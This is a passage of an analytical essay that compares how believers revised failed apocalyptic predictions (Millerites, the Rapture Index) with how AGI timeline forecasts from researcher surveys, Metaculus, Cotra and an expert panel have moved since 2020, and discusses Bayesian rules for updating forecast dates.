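Believers nevertheless took it as a success. White wrote that it gave the movement "a wonderful impetus", and Litch said that more than a thousand prominent unbelievers had written to tell him they now accepted Christianity, according to another Adventist account on EGW Writings. Nobody outside the movement seems to have checked the letters. The Millerites had also launched their own newspaper that year, which could have contributed to any growth after August. But the reported effect makes sense, because Miller's calculation used the same day-for-a-year rule and would have looked more reliable to people who thought the rule had just worked for Turkey.

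In this committed apocalyptic movement, expectation rose before the predicted date had passed, when there was no failure to explain away. Believers were responding to what they saw as evidence, and they were right to become more confident given their interpretation of events, though that interpretation was wrong. They became surer of Miller's date but didn't bring it forward.

### Signs without a calculation

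In the twentieth century, events sometimes led believers to expect the end sooner. Many evangelicals held that the rapture could come at any time and that nobody could know the date, but some of them used Israel's founding in 1948 to estimate one. In his best-seller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Hal Lindsey treated the founding as the start of the last generation before Christ's return. He put a biblical generation at about forty years, which pointed to around 1988. Edgar Whisenant arrived at the same year in *88 Reasons Why the Rapture Could Be in 1988*. Moreland reports that Camping declared the end imminent after reading Whisenant's book.

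The founding of Israel is a better sign than the fall of the Ottoman Empire, because Christian writers had predicted a Jewish return to Palestine long before 1948 and nobody disputes that the state exists. But only someone who already accepts this reading of the Bible has a reason to count forty years from 1948. The countdown is also easy to restart. Israel captured East Jerusalem in 1967, and forty years from then is 2007, so the passing of 1988 didn't have to lower anybody's expectations.

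Chase used signs even more loosely. When he predicted that a bomb would destroy New York in late November 1992, he pointed to a lunar eclipse on 9 December and a comet that would come closest to the earth on 18 December. Both events were real and known in advance, but neither had anything to do with a bomb. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in February 1993, Chase found a verse about lives "prolonged for a season and a time", decided that a season meant three months, and announced that he had been right to the second.

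Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium describes a similar change among people with no scripture to interpret. After the First World War, he says, more people came to think that some unknown future technology might destroy civilisation at some unknown date. After the Second, more expected a particular technology to do it within their lifetimes. Between the wars, the British politician Stanley Baldwin had warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. It didn't, but Landau-Taylor argues that the doomsayers felt vindicated anyway. He points out that the war killed about seven per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War killed with pikes and muskets.

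His evidence is a selection of speeches and books, which doesn't measure what most people thought. He is also a little hard on the doomsayers. Baldwin's forecast failed, but by the end of the war a single bomb could destroy a city, which gave people who had worried about ever more destructive weapons a good reason to worry more. They could expect disaster sooner because of real evidence, despite the failed forecast.

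### The Rapture Index

Todd Strandberg, an American evangelical, launched the Rapture Index online in 1995 to score signs of the end times. He explained it in a 2003 interview with Christianity Today, *The Iraq War Has Little Effect on the Rapture Index*. He scores 45 categories from one to five and adds them up, so the total can range from 45 to 225. The categories include earthquakes, globalism and technology that might serve as the "mark of the beast". He takes a higher total to mean that the world is moving faster towards the end.

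Strandberg wanted the index to keep his own impressions in check. He said he sometimes felt that many biblical predictions were coming true, then added up the scores and found that the total was falling. The index fell to 57 in 1993, reached 182 after the attacks of September 2001, and was at 174 in March 2003. He didn't expect it to fall much further, because several categories had reached their maximum and others seemed irreversible, since he thought that Europe wouldn't disband and the technology wouldn't disappear.

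He was wrong, because by early December 2004 the index was down to 144, according to Tobias in *The Rapture Index Hits 155*. That was just below the range, above 145, that then meant "fasten your seat belts". The index climbed again within weeks, and natural disasters pushed it up the following year, according to Religion News Service's *Natural Disasters Spike Christians’ ‘Rapture Index’* (2005). It set a record of 189 in October 2016. In 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, it went as low as 176.

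Contrary signs can therefore lower the index, which a simple story about closed minds would not predict. But Strandberg decides what counts as a contrary sign. He fixed the categories in advance, but he scores them according to his own view of the news. Vice's *Prepare to Be Left Behind* reports that in 2012 he gave "liberalism" a four because he thought the media's election coverage was more biased than ever. The theologian Kim Riddlebarger, who grew up with the same kind of end-times belief, objects in *Trouble In the Middle East* that the list of 45 signs owes more to the site's assumptions than to the New Testament. He suspects that the 2020 dip came from the site owners' support for President Trump, but this is only a guess.

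The scale has also changed. In his newsletter, Glacial Errata (2025), Colin Dickey compares archived copies of the site and finds that the seat-belt threshold rose from 145 to 160 in one week of February 2007, without any announcement. Dickey thinks Strandberg had to reset his expectations because the total had stayed high for so long without the rapture arriving. That is plausible, although the 2004 reading shows that the total hadn't stayed above the old threshold the whole time. If Dickey is right, Strandberg discounted signs that had led to nothing without admitting that they were poor signs.

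No reading of the index could show that the rapture isn't coming. Strandberg calls it a speedometer and said that the rapture could happen with the total at 120. Both alarm and calm can also count as signs that the end is near. One of his 45 categories is "date setting", so a burst of predictions by other people can raise the score. Yet he told Christianity Today that public indifference was probably one of the most significant signs, since the Bible says the end will come when people don't expect it.

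Other prophecy writers do let contrary news affect their expectations. When a 2025 Gallup poll showed Americans trusting churches a little more, a ministry called The King Is Coming asked in *Europe Moves to Place More Sanctions on Iran* whether this could "buy a little more time" before Christ's return. It also wondered whether the recovery would be temporary.

The clearest test comes from a personal blog, End Times Forecaster. Its writer suspected that the last seven years of history had begun in 2022, which would mean Christ's thousand-year reign would start in 2029. He listed six developments he expected to follow, including a worldwide financial collapse and the death of a quarter of the world's population. He wrote that if they hadn't begun to appear by the end of spring 2026, he would conclude that the seven years had not started in 2022, and he mentioned 2032 as another possibility.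 No such collapse or mass death had occurred by then. By his own rule, he should have abandoned the 2029 date three years before it arrived and moved to a later one.

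## How far have AGI forecasts moved since 2020?

Since 2020, AI researchers, amateur forecasters and professional analysts have all moved their AGI forecasts to earlier dates. The changes range from about a year to almost 50 years, depending on who made the forecast and what they were forecasting. No prophet in the cases above replaced a date that was still in the future with an earlier one.

### Surveys of AI researchers

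AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they used almost identical questions. One question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents leave out tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They consider what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

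Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. The median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put that date at 2061 for the 2016 survey, 2060 for the 2022 survey and 2047 for the 2023 survey. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it by a year. The date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

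ChatGPT came out between the last two of these surveys. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), researchers answered the earlier one between June and August 2022, a few months before the release. They answered the later one in October 2023, after GPT-4 and several rivals had appeared. This timing fits the evidence-tracking reading but doesn't establish it, because two well-publicised open letters about the dangers of AI also appeared in 2023, and researchers may have responded to the public mood as well as to the systems.

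Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Both surveys covered 32 of the same tasks, and on average the expected date moved only one year earlier, though for 11 tasks it moved later. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance also moved by just two years, from 2029 to 2027. This is partly because researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for change. But someone who now thinks machines will do everything 13 years sooner might be expected to bring the individual tasks forward by more than a year.

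Before 2020, forecasts had been moving later if anything. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, most of them in autumn 2019. Their median date for machines that could beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks was 2060. Recalculating the 2016 results by the same method gave 2058, so opinion had barely changed. Because machines had to beat only the median worker, this definition was easier to meet than the one AI Impacts used, and one might have expected an earlier date.

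Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their old answers. This group got the original definition, and its median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small to rule out chance, but the same people answering the same question showed no sign of the later shift toward earlier dates.

The 2019 respondents had noticed progress in some areas. They expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 respondents had said 2059. Evidently, researchers could become much more optimistic about AI's writing ability without expecting AI to be able to do everything any sooner.

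Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys going back to 1972 and found that most had given dates between 2035 and 2050, and that most estimates since 2016 had fallen between 2040 and 2070. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that first appeared in short form in 2014, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The 2023 median of 2047 is within that range, so some of the change in 2023 may have been a return to an earlier view, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different groups of experts.

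AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites one result from the survey, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The equivalent estimate in 2023 was 27 years, or about 2050. A four-year difference on one question could easily come from how the answers were combined, but it does suggest that researchers hadn't all kept moving their dates earlier after 2023, at least for mathematics.

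### How the wording changes the date

In each survey, AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for HLMI, although the two milestones seem similar because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

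*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same gap in the individual answers. The median answer was 50% among respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and 10% among those asked for the chance of full automation within 50 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they suggest some possible reasons. People in the second group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed. Some people may also have estimated when employers would actually replace their workers, although they were instructed not to.

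Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation, from 2164 to 2116. As a share of the time remaining, the two shifts were almost the same. The time left until HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the time left until full automation fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. The wording of the question therefore changes the date a great deal but the proportional shift very little, which is a good reason to take the shift more seriously than either date.

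Another choice of wording affects the forecast. Half the respondents give the year by which they think HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half give the chance that it arrives by a fixed year. In 2023 the forecast was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Grace and colleagues point out that even 34 years is less than the combined figure of 37 years in the 2022 survey, but because the 2023 survey took place a year later, the date moved only from about 2060 to 2057. Comparing answers from the same method in both years would be fairer and would probably show a larger change.

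Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median response instead of averaging, as Grace and colleagues had. This gave a date of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He isn't at all sure that the median is the better choice. He also found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the full automation date. The claim that researchers expect AGI by 2047 therefore relies on the earliest of three defensible dates from a single survey.

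### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. It combines its members' forecasts into a community prediction. Members can revise their forecasts at any time, so the community prediction shows changes that occasional surveys miss.

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. The user Anthony opened the easier one in January 2020. It concerns a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a short list of tests, including a Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) and an old video game. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. It requires a system that can pass a longer and tougher Turing test and has enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car.

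| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The figure for early 2020 is the least certain. It comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), which gives the July 2023 median and describes it as about 25 years earlier than the early 2020 prediction. The two figures for early 2026 come from copies of the Metaculus page saved by the website Longterm Wiki.

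If the 2020 figure is roughly right, the prediction for weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier in three and a half years, nearly twice as far as the researchers' date for HLMI. After July 2023 it moved later. The median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had already moved from January 2026 to December 2026 by the end of 2024, more than a year before the earlier date arrived. By the second half of 2026, it was September 2027.

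A critic could fairly call this postponement. But the forecasters gave January 2026 only even odds, so they weren't proved wrong when the date passed. The tests may also explain part of the delay, because a system has to pass all of them and AI companies have little reason to spend effort on an old video game.

The median forecast for general AI has gone back and forth. It moved almost two years earlier between December 2024 and February 2025, more than three years later by October, and then about two and a half years earlier by the second half of 2026, for a net move of only 14 months earlier. The forecasters are also very unsure. The middle half of the latest combined forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a much wider range than any of these movements.

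### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, produced one of the most influential AI forecasts of its time. She tried to predict when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would need, based on biological comparisons such as the computing power of a human brain. She then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much more efficient algorithms would become, and how much a company or government would be willing to spend. Her median estimate was about 2050.

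In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, she moved her own median to about 2040. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten quote her explanation, in which she attributes most of the change to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to new AI systems or other events in the world.

By her account, one of the best-known forecasts of the period moved ten years closer largely without new evidence from AI systems, which doesn't fit well with a simple version of the view that forecasts track evidence. One commenter suspects that social pressure influenced the original estimate, and finds it a little suspicious that she later moved in the same direction as the people around her. Another replies that the estimate was too late mainly because of one input, the speed of algorithmic progress, and that she had used the only study of it available at the time.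 The first commenter answers that she later made about five changes that brought the date closer, none of them a simple increase in that input, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 if she had wanted one.

It is hard to tell from outside whether social pressure affected the 2020 forecast. If it did, it made the date later, because many people would have found a forecast of AGI within twenty years eccentric. This differs from the pressure in the failed-prophecy model, where members of a group encourage one another to keep expecting the event.

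### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments). Panellists gave their AGI timelines in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the institute reports the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

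The panel's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This is easier in some ways than HLMI, which covers physical work and has to be cheaper than people, but it sets a high standard of performance. The forecast is also for the year when more than half of the panellists will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first does.

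The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. A forecaster who held all the median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of 80%. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional forecast reached 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point is halfway between the conditional forecast's 50% mark in 2050 and its 75% mark in 2065, or at about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between them. The calculation is rough, because no actual expert need hold all of these median views, but it shows that a typical panellist is more cautious than the 2050 date suggests.

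The panel's answers show a recent change in a belief related to expert timelines, but they can't show whether the timelines themselves have moved since 2020. In summer 2025, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The panellists answered the same question again in the eighth wave.

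Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, average expectations rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had started out more sceptical and moved about twice as far. About three-quarters of people stayed within a point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point.

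### Did the same people change their minds?

An average forecast can change when new people join the group, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters say 2040 and five say 2080, for an average of 2060. If ten more join and all say 2040, the average falls to 2050. The 264 repeat panellists are useful because new members can't have changed their average.

A change in respondents could have moved the forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys, which mostly reach different people each time. In 2023 the team also widened its pool from researchers at two publication venues to those at six, though Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. They found that respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the others. But even if this group's share of the sample had grown by 30 percentage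 points, the average would have moved by only about three years, well short of the 13-year shift.

People who choose to answer may also differ from those who don't. In 2023, AI Impacts received replies from 15% of the researchers it reached (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. This bias could make the date too early in every survey, but it could explain the shift only if it had become much stronger between 2022 and 2023.

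Committed believers in AI risk can't account for much of the result either. AI Impacts didn't mention risk in its invitation, and it offered respondents $50. When it asked how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, only about 10% said the subject was a particular interest. Most of the people behind the 2047 date therefore had little personal stake in AGI arriving soon, beyond working in the field.

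Newcomers could easily affect the median forecast on Metaculus. About 1,500 people had forecast the date of general AI by February 2025, and about 1,800 by October, when the median date was three years later than in February. The site's totals don't show whether the new forecasters predicted later dates or the earlier ones had changed their minds.

A chart from April 2026 tracks individual forecasters who had each given at least two dated forecasts for roughly the same kind of AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, several moved their dates later, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, while only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the chart who changed their forecast moved it earlier, and some have done so again since. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines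 Update*, now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

The individuals moved in the same directions as the Metaculus median, which suggests that new members weren't the main cause of its swings. But the chart is only a rough check, because its compiler had to judge whether people meant similar things by AGI, rounded their forecasts to four dates, and estimated some of the ranges. It also includes only people who publish forecasts, and they are more likely to publish a new one when they have changed their minds. The chart is therefore better evidence of the direction of change than of how common change was.

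### Where the shift is large

The big changes came between 2020 and 2023. The researchers' date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, and their HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier, and Cotra's moved about ten. These forecasters used different definitions and methods, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that expectations changed. However, the Metaculus figure depends on one second-hand report, and the HLMI shift followed several years in which researchers had become slightly more cautious.

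Changes since then have been smaller and less consistent. The Metaculus date for general AI is a little over a year earlier than it was at the end of 2024, after moving two or three years in both directions. The date for weakly general AI is later than it was in 2023. Repeat members of the expert panel expect AI to matter somewhat more than they did in 2025, but few changed their minds much.

The sources shouldn't be combined into one timeline because they asked different people about different things. The researchers' 2047 is for machines that can do all work, including physical work, while the expert panel's 2050 is for office work and assumes that AGI arrives this century. The later date therefore doesn't show that experts became more cautious between 2023 and 2026. Forecasts also differ between groups in the same year. The superforecasters on the panel said 2047 a few months before the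 Metaculus median stood at 2030. That 17-year gap is larger than most of the changes that either researchers or Metaculus members have made over time.

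## How should a forecast date move while the event has not happened?

Forecasters should move their AGI date later as time passes without AGI, even without learning anything new about AI, because some of the years in which it might have arrived are gone. How fast the date moves depends on how they spread the probability over future years.

### Drift without evidence

The simplest forecast gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year, say 3.4%. The chance of going twenty years without AGI is then 0.966 to the power of 20, or about 50%, so the median arrival date is twenty years away. After a decade without AGI, a forecaster who hasn't changed their mind about the yearly chance will still put the median twenty years away, which is ten years later than the original date.

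Another forecaster spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the 80 years from 2021 to 2100, which puts the median at the start of 2061. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2026, the forecaster must spread the probability over the remaining 75 years, and the median moves to the middle of 2063. The date is now two and a half years later, but the time left until it has fallen from 40 years to 37.5.

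A date can reasonably recede faster than this. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that someone who starts with no idea how likely success is should, after n failures, put the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). With one try a year, 20 failures put the median 21 years away, and 30 failures put it 31 years away. The date moves two years later every year because each failure makes the problem look harder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that adapts Laplace's rule to AGI. Its central estimates are around the middle of the century, but they can be as early as the 2030s if Davidson allows for the rapid growth in computing power used for AI research.

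A forecast date that slips by a year or two every year is therefore not in itself a sign of bias. The forecaster with the even spread gave 2063 its share of the probability from the start, unlike prophets who name a single day and so give no chance to any later day.

### What an earlier date requires

Moving a date earlier takes evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in response to evidence, shows how much.

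The same even spread gives a 25% probability to the early hypothesis, that AGI arrives between 2021 and 2040, and 75% to the late hypothesis, that it arrives between 2041 and 2100. The odds of early against late are 1 to 3, and the median is still 2061.

Now suppose a new language model does something surprising. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this if AGI is coming early, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI is coming late. If those probabilities are 60% and 20%, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 3 become 3 to 3, and each hypothesis now has a 50% chance. Half the probability now falls before 2041, so 2041 is the new median.

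If the evidence is nine times more likely under the early hypothesis, the odds become 9 to 3 in its favor, which gives it a 75% chance of being true. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 3.75% a year. The cumulative probability reaches 50% after 13.3 years, in 2034.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of early AGI, in 2021 | Median, in 2021 | Median, in 2026 after five uneventful years |
|---|---|---|---|
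| 1 (no evidence) | 25% | 2061 | mid-2063 |
| 3 | 50% | 2041 | mid-2048 |
| 9 | 75% | 2034 | late 2036 |

The dates in the last column are later because five years without AGI are evidence against the early hypothesis. Those years make up a quarter of the early period, so the chance of seeing no AGI by 2026 was 75% on the early hypothesis and 100% on the late one. This likelihood ratio of 0.75 lowers the odds of early AGI from 1:3 to 1:4. Just to keep the date at 2061, the forecaster would need other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. So a date that barely moves for six years, as the AI researchers' date did between 2016 and 2022, may reflect some evidence of progress.

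Modest evidence can move a forecast date a long way. In this example, a likelihood ratio of only 2.4 moves the date from 2061 to 2047, about as far as the researchers' date moved in 2023. The same evidence also moves a late date further than an early one. The first factor of three brings the median forward by 20 years, and the second by only seven. Real forecasts don't divide so neatly, and a different split would give different figures, but the number of years a date moves is a poor measure of how much the forecaster has learned.

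### Can forecasters see their own revisions coming?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a 2023 essay on predictable updating that forecasters can often predict the direction of a change in their forecast, but should expect the possible changes to average out to zero. If they expect next year's evidence to bring the date forward on average, it seems that they should bring it forward now. Carlsmith argues that it isn't quite right to conclude from this, as people often do, that nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise.

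Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is about to read an election result in a newspaper and is 99% sure that Donald Trump won. This person should expect a 99% chance of becoming one percentage point more confident and a 1% chance of becoming 99 points less confident, so the expected change is zero.

The drift towards later dates works in the same way. In 2021, the forecaster with the even spread has a 94% chance of seeing five years pass without AGI and moving the date two and a half years later. The other 6% is the chance that AGI arrives in those years, on average 37.5 years before the median. Weighted by their chances, the two changes are each about 2.3 years and cancel out, so the forecaster can be almost certain of moving the date later and still be unbiased.

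Evidence also has to be able to move a forecast both ways. With the probabilities above, the surprising language model has a 30% chance of appearing. If it does, the chance of early AGI rises from 25% to 50%. If it doesn't, that chance has to fall to about 14%, which moves the median to 2066. (The rule applies exactly to probabilities and to the mean date. The median can change a little on average, and in this case the expected change is two and a half years earlier.)

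A forecaster's current probability also limits how likely they should think it is to rise sharply. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise, the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later would exceed their current one. Someone who gives early AGI a 25% chance should therefore think it at most one-third likely that they will ever give it 75%.

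Carlsmith thinks he broke this rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implies that if such AI arrived, he would think catastrophe only about 8% likely. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his estimate. He suspects he was reacting at a gut level to things he already expected. The same could happen with dates if someone accepts that AI will keep improving but still brings their date forward every time a new model impresses them.

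He adds that people shouldn't keep a bad estimate just to be consistent. If the old number was wrong, they should say so and change it. A large revision may therefore show that the earlier forecast was careless, without showing that anything is wrong with the new one.

A forecaster can even expect to revise towards an outcome they think is unlikely. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The person should be 80% sure that they will see no sign and will raise their estimate to 10%, while still expecting to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely this century but probably safe can expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches.

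### Runs of revisions in one direction

A long run of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious if the forecaster is responding to news and not just to the passing of time, because it may mean they are learning too slowly. Suppose they see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 but treat it as 3, so they move the date to 2041 instead of 2034. If they account for the rest over the next few years, the date will keep moving earlier without new evidence, in a way an observer could have predicted.

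People seem to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters do the same, a breakthrough would lead them to revise their dates several times in one direction, while a stream of minor news would make the dates swing back and forth.

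But even a forecaster who responds correctly to evidence can revise a date in the same direction several times in a row. Suppose there will be three separate pieces of news, each with a 60% chance of being encouraging if AGI is coming early and a 20% chance if it is coming late. A forecaster who gives early AGI a 25% chance should put the chance that all three will be encouraging at only 6%. If AGI is coming early, the chance is about 22%. Such a run would be a surprise, but it could easily happen to someone whose first forecast was reasonable but too late.

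It takes forecasts on many unrelated questions to tell whether forecasters are learning slowly or were honestly surprised. If a hundred people bring their AGI dates forward after trying ChatGPT, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred, because they are all reacting to the same news.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a formal test for forecasts of yes-or-no events. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. If the forecaster revises correctly, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

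They illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two results are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming surer will have too much movement, while someone who underreacts to evidence will tend to have too little.

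Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, even though few of the forecasters probably had a prophecy to defend on these questions. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, came close to passing the test once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like noise.

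The test is of little use for AGI forecasts so far. Movement has to match the reduction in uncertainty only on average, so a single forecaster can show more movement than reduction by chance. For example, a forecaster who raises the probability of early AGI from 25% to 50% and then to 75% has a movement of 0.125 but is no less uncertain than before. For a single forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin give 2.69 as a level of movement that would be hard to explain by chance, and few AGI forecasters have revised often enough to come near it.

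A series of dates alone is also not enough to run the test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if we don't know how uncertain a person was at each step, any series of expected values, however erratic, could have come from someone who revises correctly. Regular forecasts of the chance of AGI by, say, 2040 would be more useful than median dates. But Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift in one direction, which is the pattern that matters most here.

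### Is AGI always twenty years away?

People often complain that AI forecasters always predict AGI in about twenty years. On this view, that is soon enough to make the forecasters' work seem important, but late enough that nobody will prove them wrong during their careers.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 to test whether such predictions cluster around 20 years ahead. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. They called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check were within five years of the predictor's expected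 death, which gave this quasi-religious explanation little support.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts using a spreadsheet column that recorded how each prediction was made, not who made it. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by type of predictor and found that 36% of all predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for AGI researchers and 27% for other AI researchers. Predictions tended to cluster in that range, but most overall were outside it.

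Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 predictions known to have failed had set dates about as far ahead as the whole set did, and they inferred that recent predictions probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. If people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had divided their predictions evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead, then by the end of 2010 all the ten-year predictions would have failed, but only the oldest of the thirty-year ones. Failed predictions should therefore be shorter-range on average than the full set. If they aren't, the older and newer predictions must have been different.

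AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* allows a more useful, direct comparison of older and newer predictions. It is a corrected version of the same collection, with 65 predictions left after duplicates and other unsuitable entries were removed. The correlation between the year of a prediction and how many years away it put AI is only 0.13, so the distance hardly changed over time. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a change to show. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, which suggests that the earliest predictors were more optimistic.

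Even a constant distance to the forecast date wouldn't prove that forecasters were ignoring the world. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. For example, the forecaster with a constant 3.4% yearly chance would say "twenty years" in 1980, 2000 and 2020, only because they thought AGI was no easier to predict than before. This defence works only if nothing has happened to change the yearly chance. AI changed a great deal over those forty years, so a forecaster who never altered the distance would have to explain why none of those changes mattered.

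*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats the complaint about recent surveys that AGI is always about two decades away. It notes that the researchers' 2023 median of 2047 was still within that usual range, and leaves open whether progress in AI has really broken the old pattern. But the median was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The date therefore moved earlier between surveys, whereas it would have moved later if researchers had always said twenty years.

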